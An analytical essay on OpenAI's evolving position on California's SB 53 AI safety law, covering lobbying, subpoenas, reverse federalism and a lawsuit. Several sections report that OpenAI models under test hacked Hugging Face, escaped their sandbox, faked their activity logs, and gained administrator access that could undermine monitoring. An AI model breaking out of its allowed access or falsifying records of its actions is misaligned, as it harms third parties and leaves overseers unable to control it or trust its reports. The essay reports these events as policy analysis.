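Anthropic had endorsed the bill before it passed, and Axios described it as the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. Anthropic agreed with OpenAI that frontier safety is ideally a federal matter, but in the letter that the committee quotes, it argued that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington." It also warned that without the law, competition might push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. Anthropic's position on federal regulation is better than OpenAI's because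 it explains what should happen in the years before Congress acts. The law would also serve Anthropic's interests by binding competitors to practices Anthropic already followed.

Lehane later wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI had "worked to improve" SB 53, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). If he meant that the company had argued for a federal route to compliance, the claim is defensible, since the final law contains one. But his letter proposed no improvements to the bill's safety duties.

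### Had OpenAI opposed the bill?

OpenAI stated its opposition to SB 1047 in Kwon's 2024 letter, but reports differ on whether it opposed SB 53. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* put OpenAI and Meta among the bill's "most vocal opponents," and GigaLaw's *California Law Requires AI Companies to Disclose Safety Protocols* described the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with them. Nolan wrote only that OpenAI "did not endorse the bill." By contrast, KQED reported that other AI developers besides Anthropic "got behind Wiener's effort" this time, although its only example was Meta.

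The committee recorded no formal opposition from OpenAI to SB 53. Convergence Now's *What California's First AI Safety Law Means for OpenAI, Meta, and Google* wrongly says that the company's letter urged Newsom not to sign the bill. Lehane made no such request in the letter, which he wrote before the legislature passed the bill.

The evidence that OpenAI lobbied privately against SB 53 is weaker than the headlines suggest. GovTech bases its account of OpenAI's objections on the letter, and *SB 53, the landmark AI transparency bill* also cites the letter when it says that OpenAI "had lobbied against such legislation." Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that critics, who had argued loudly in public in 2024, were now making their case mostly in Wiener's office. The opponents of SB 1047 it names are Andreessen Horowitz, the startup investor Y Combinator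 and trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress. OpenAI may have had similar meetings, but these reports do not describe any.

Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, reports that the trade groups CCIA and the Chamber of Progress asked Newsom to veto the bill. He notes that such groups count some of the leading AI companies as members, but does not specify which companies belong to which group. Even if OpenAI belonged to one of them, the group's position would be poor evidence of OpenAI's own, because members often disagree.

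OpenAI's public requests are the best evidence of its opposition. The New York Times lists it among the companies that pushed for federal legislation to block a patchwork of state rules. Lehane's proposal would also have freed OpenAI from almost everything in SB 53 without stopping the bill from becoming law. OpenAI did not publicly oppose the bill's passage, but it would be misleading to call the company neutral. Its position was closest to that of the groups that opposed the bill unless amended, except that OpenAI never said what it would do if California refused its requests.

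### The Encode subpoena

Nathan Calvin made a more serious accusation on 10 October 2025, alleging that OpenAI had tried to intimidate critics while the legislature was still debating SB 53. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees that had co-sponsored the bill. Goldman reported that in August a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, at his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI had issued the subpoena in its court fight with Elon Musk over the company's original nonprofit mission. Calvin said it demanded all his private communications about SB 53.

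Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in that case, but Calvin said Musk did not fund the group. He accused OpenAI of using "the pretext of their lawsuit against Elon Musk to intimidate their critics." He also argued that Lehane's proposal could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main requirements. Calvin waited until after the signing to speak out because he did not want a quarrel between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill. He did so partly because Lehane claimed to have improved it.

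Some of the critics knew OpenAI well. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great," and acknowledged he might be risking his career. He thought Musk was trying to harm OpenAI, but said the company could fight him using public information and had many productive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53. Helen Toner, a former board member who took part in the failed 2023 attempt to remove Altman, criticized "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in OpenAI's policy work.

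Kwon replied that Encode had supported Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding, which raised legitimate questions. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He added that subpoenas are a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit, and posted an excerpt that he said showed all the documents OpenAI had requested.

Kwon's explanation is reasonable for questions about Encode's funding and its contacts with Musk, but much less convincing for a demand covering everything Calvin had written privately about a pending bill, most of which would have had no obvious connection to Musk. Even a subpoena with a legitimate legal purpose can frighten a small organization. OpenAI also subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group, the Midas Project, had supported SB 53. He said he would happily have answered a question about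 Musk's money, but OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

None of this proves that OpenAI meant to stop SB 53. The requests to Johnston concerned OpenAI's governance and investors, and Encode had given the company a reason to be interested in it by joining the argument in the Musk case. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not responded since.

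## OpenAI's position since SB 53 took effect

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. By early February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group whose founder OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, was accusing OpenAI of breaking the law. The group claimed that OpenAI had not followed its own published safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

Altman had said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity, which meant OpenAI thought it could help someone do serious damage. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

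OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, although the company had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project was not persuaded, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Encode's Nathan Calvin also rejected the explanation, writing that the criteria did not "look ambiguous" to him.

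OpenAI could easily have fixed the wording before the release, since SB 53 lets companies revise their frameworks. It instead explained the rule in a report on the model in question, which looks careless at best. Whether this was a violation would depend on how a court read the framework. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No ruling or penalty has been reported since.

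### Reverse federalism

By July 2026 OpenAI was presenting SB 53 as a model for other states. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) called this approach "reverse federalism." Under it, states would pass laws that mirrored one another until they amounted to a national standard, and Congress could then build on them.

Lehane said the state laws should all require developers to publish a safety framework along with their risk assessments and the results, report serious safety incidents, and undergo independent audits. He credited California with the disclosure rules, New York with showing that a second state could adopt them, and Illinois with adding independent verification. The Illinois law, SB 315, was the first in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety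 Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

Lehane's support for audits was a real change for OpenAI. The California legislature had dropped the audit requirement from SB 53 in 2025, so OpenAI was now endorsing a stricter rule than the one it faced in California. He also no longer asked states to accept a signature on the EU's Code or a federal agreement in place of their own requirements.

Lehane still opposed states managing significant national security risks or carrying out "highly technical reviews," which he thought federal experts with access to classified systems could do better. He wanted CAISI to play a central role in testing the most advanced models. Kwon had made much the same argument in 2024, but against state regulation of frontier models in general. Lehane used it only against states doing the testing and making national security decisions, which SB 53 does not require California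 to do.

Lehane also warned states against "policy creep," meaning provisions beyond the three elements. Those elements do not include whistleblower protection, which SB 53 contains. He listed it only among his requirements for a federal law.

### Is SB 53 strong enough to copy?

The value of this plan depends on the laws that Congress would be copying. ARI, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, had argued in November 2025 that SB 53 was a good first step but would be "woefully inadequate as a federal framework." It identified four gaps:

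- **Verification:** The law gives the state no systematic way to check that companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.
- **Standards:** A company could publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing, or drop a commitment by publishing a new version.
- **Updating:** California can amend its laws every year, but Congress can take years to amend a federal one even when most people agree on the change. ARI wanted a federal agency to have the power to adjust which models and incidents the law covers.
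- **Emergencies:** Nobody gains any power to act if a catastrophe is about to happen.

The audits Lehane endorsed would help with the first gap but much less with the second, because an auditor can truthfully report that a company followed a weak framework. The third gap is the most serious for reverse federalism. A modest law is a reasonable start for a state that can strengthen it the next year, but as a national standard it could do harm if it replaced stronger state laws and Congress then did not strengthen it.

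Ziosi and colleagues (2026) viewed SB 53 more favorably in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They called it a critical first step and a way to collect evidence about AI risks that could improve later laws. But they also wrote that it should not be the last step in how the country governs advanced AI, and that California would have to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

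### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The break-in had not killed or injured anyone or caused a catastrophe, so the only category that could apply was the one for models that deceive their developers. That category does not cover tests designed to provoke deception, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

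It is debatable whether that exclusion applies, because OpenAI set up the test to measure hacking, which is not obviously the same as designing it to provoke deception. Mission Local reported that the models' agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have had to show that the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said more generally that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

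A report to the state would not have informed the public, because SB 53 keeps individual incident reports confidential. People learned about the hack from Hugging Face, OpenAI, and two research groups that OpenAI allowed to investigate, METR and Redwood Research. The groups' investigation covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

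Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not think the work was finished. In September he told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the hack, and that critics who had dismissed his warnings as science fiction had been wrong. The two views are consistent, since he wrote SB 53 to be a bill Newsom would sign. The outside audits in SB 1047 might have exposed weak security at OpenAI earlier, but an annual audit could also have missed the flaw that let the models out.

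### OpenAI's request in August

On 21 August, a month after disclosing the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which draws on Politico's reporting, described OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, before any release. It defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

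In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026), Lehane described a further duty for developers to notify another organization promptly in writing if a model under development broke into its protected systems. He wrote that OpenAI had already advocated this in California. He also supported federal reporting requirements for other serious incidents.

In the Hugging Face case, the monitoring requirement would have been more useful than the notice requirement, because a developer can't warn a victim about an attack it doesn't know its models are carrying out. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests.

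The definition also covered only break-ins at other organizations, so it would not have required monitoring for an attack confined to the developer's own systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI's agents carried out such an attack and gained administrator-level access to critical company systems. Agents with that access could interfere with the monitoring itself. OpenAI's separate request for stronger internal security would have addressed some of this danger, but the state would not necessarily have learned when that security failed.

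The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico thought it unclear whether there was time to pass the amendment. It probably failed, since Lehane's 9 September list of OpenAI-supported California bills awaiting Newsom's decision did not include an amendment to SB 53. Lehane did write that OpenAI had expanded its own monitoring, including of its new Astra model, so the company had not waited for the legislature to act.

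### The four bills in September

Lehane endorsed four other California bills in the same post. All of them had passed the legislature and were on their way to Newsom.

| Bill | What it would do | Who would have new duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Create a process for designating independent organizations that can assess AI risks | Organizations seeking the designation |
| AB 1405 | Set registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors | AI auditors |
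| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Companies whose companion chatbots children and teenagers use |
| AB 1864 | Require screening under federal standards, as a safeguard against biological threats | Gene-synthesis companies and makers of benchtop synthesis equipment |

As Lehane described them, none of the four would require a frontier developer to have its work on catastrophic risk audited. SB 813 and AB 1405 would help create the supply of trustworthy auditors that a later audit requirement would need. SB 1119 would burden OpenAI most directly, but it concerns young users rather than frontier safety.

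OpenAI endorsed the bills after the legislature had passed them, so its support could not have affected the legislative votes. It could still have influenced Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 at the same stage. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. He still preferred that the federal government require independent assessments, but he wrote that California could help set the rules until Congress acted.

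He was also asking Congress for more than OpenAI had in 2024, when the company endorsed a safety bill that relied on voluntary standards. He now wanted mandatory national requirements for the few laboratories building the most capable systems, and shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The suit does not appear to rely on SB 53. The complaint's title page cites only the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the unfair competition claim into allegations that OpenAI created a public nuisance, deceived people and acted unfairly, and does not mention SB 53 either.

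Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about how safely it was working, and failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 can make it illegal for a company not to follow an internal policy that is part of its published framework, but the complaint's opening presents OpenAI's alleged failure as evidence that its assurances were misleading.

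The older laws also let Bonta seek more remedies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from those he considers dangerous. He is also seeking civil penalties, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). Even SB 53's maximum fine for a violation would barely affect a company of OpenAI's size.

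Bonta's complaint shows how little the state learns through SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major lab had found. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack and would keep working constructively with the attorney general.

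### Why OpenAI's position shifted

The hack is the best explanation for the August request, which dealt with the same kind of event that OpenAI had just disclosed. But it cannot explain the whole shift, because Lehane endorsed independent audits on 15 July, six days before OpenAI announced its part in the hack.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes a commercial explanation from Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared. He said the new rules could become a "moat" against smaller developers but might also be necessary. OpenAI said its new safeguards had come at "great cost," and a year earlier it had argued that small companies could not bear such burdens. Kimura's concern would be stronger if the new duties reached small companies, but SB 53 already spares them its strictest duties, and in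 September Lehane wrote that federal safety requirements should not apply to startups.

Binding rules could also help OpenAI against its large rivals in a more respectable way, by requiring safety measures those rivals might not otherwise take. According to The Next Web, a Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leading companies were in a position to ease off, and asked whether xAI "would ever slow down voluntarily." A company that expects to spend heavily on safety has good reason to want its competitors to do the same, and the public would benefit if they did.

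Other observers pointed to reputation as a motive. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider gave the cynical reading that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) had warned before the August request that self-serving hype about the hack was steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. Bonta's allegations are better evidence for this view than either comment. Vinyas argued that if OpenAI had stonewalled the investigation, it was hard to believe that its public statements about transparency were in good faith. But even a proven refusal would not settle the question, because a company facing a lawsuit may withhold records on its lawyers' advice while sincerely wanting a general disclosure rule.

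Calvin welcomed OpenAI's request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers, and it helped for them to hear it from OpenAI. But he found the company's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny" given its conduct in 2025, and thought reverse federalism looked like "normal federalism." Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was harsher about the industry as a whole. He wrote in the Guardian that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails," and that less than a year earlier some of those now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

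Wiener wanted companies to do more than support new laws. In September he joined the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws in asking AI companies to agree to pace development until safety research caught up, with outside parties verifying compliance. He was running for Congress at the time, and Mission Local reported that he had benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The employees were acting on their own, so their support is little evidence of either company's policy.

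OpenAI's wish for a single national standard accounts for more of its record than any other explanation. Kwon opposed SB 1047 partly because he feared a patchwork of state laws, and Lehane gave the same reason for supporting deemed compliance in 2025 and reverse federalism in 2026. With Congress deadlocked, state laws that matched had become the most practical way to get uniform rules. But OpenAI did not need to support audits or ask for monitoring during training to get uniformity, since states could just as easily have all adopted the weaker rules already in SB 53.
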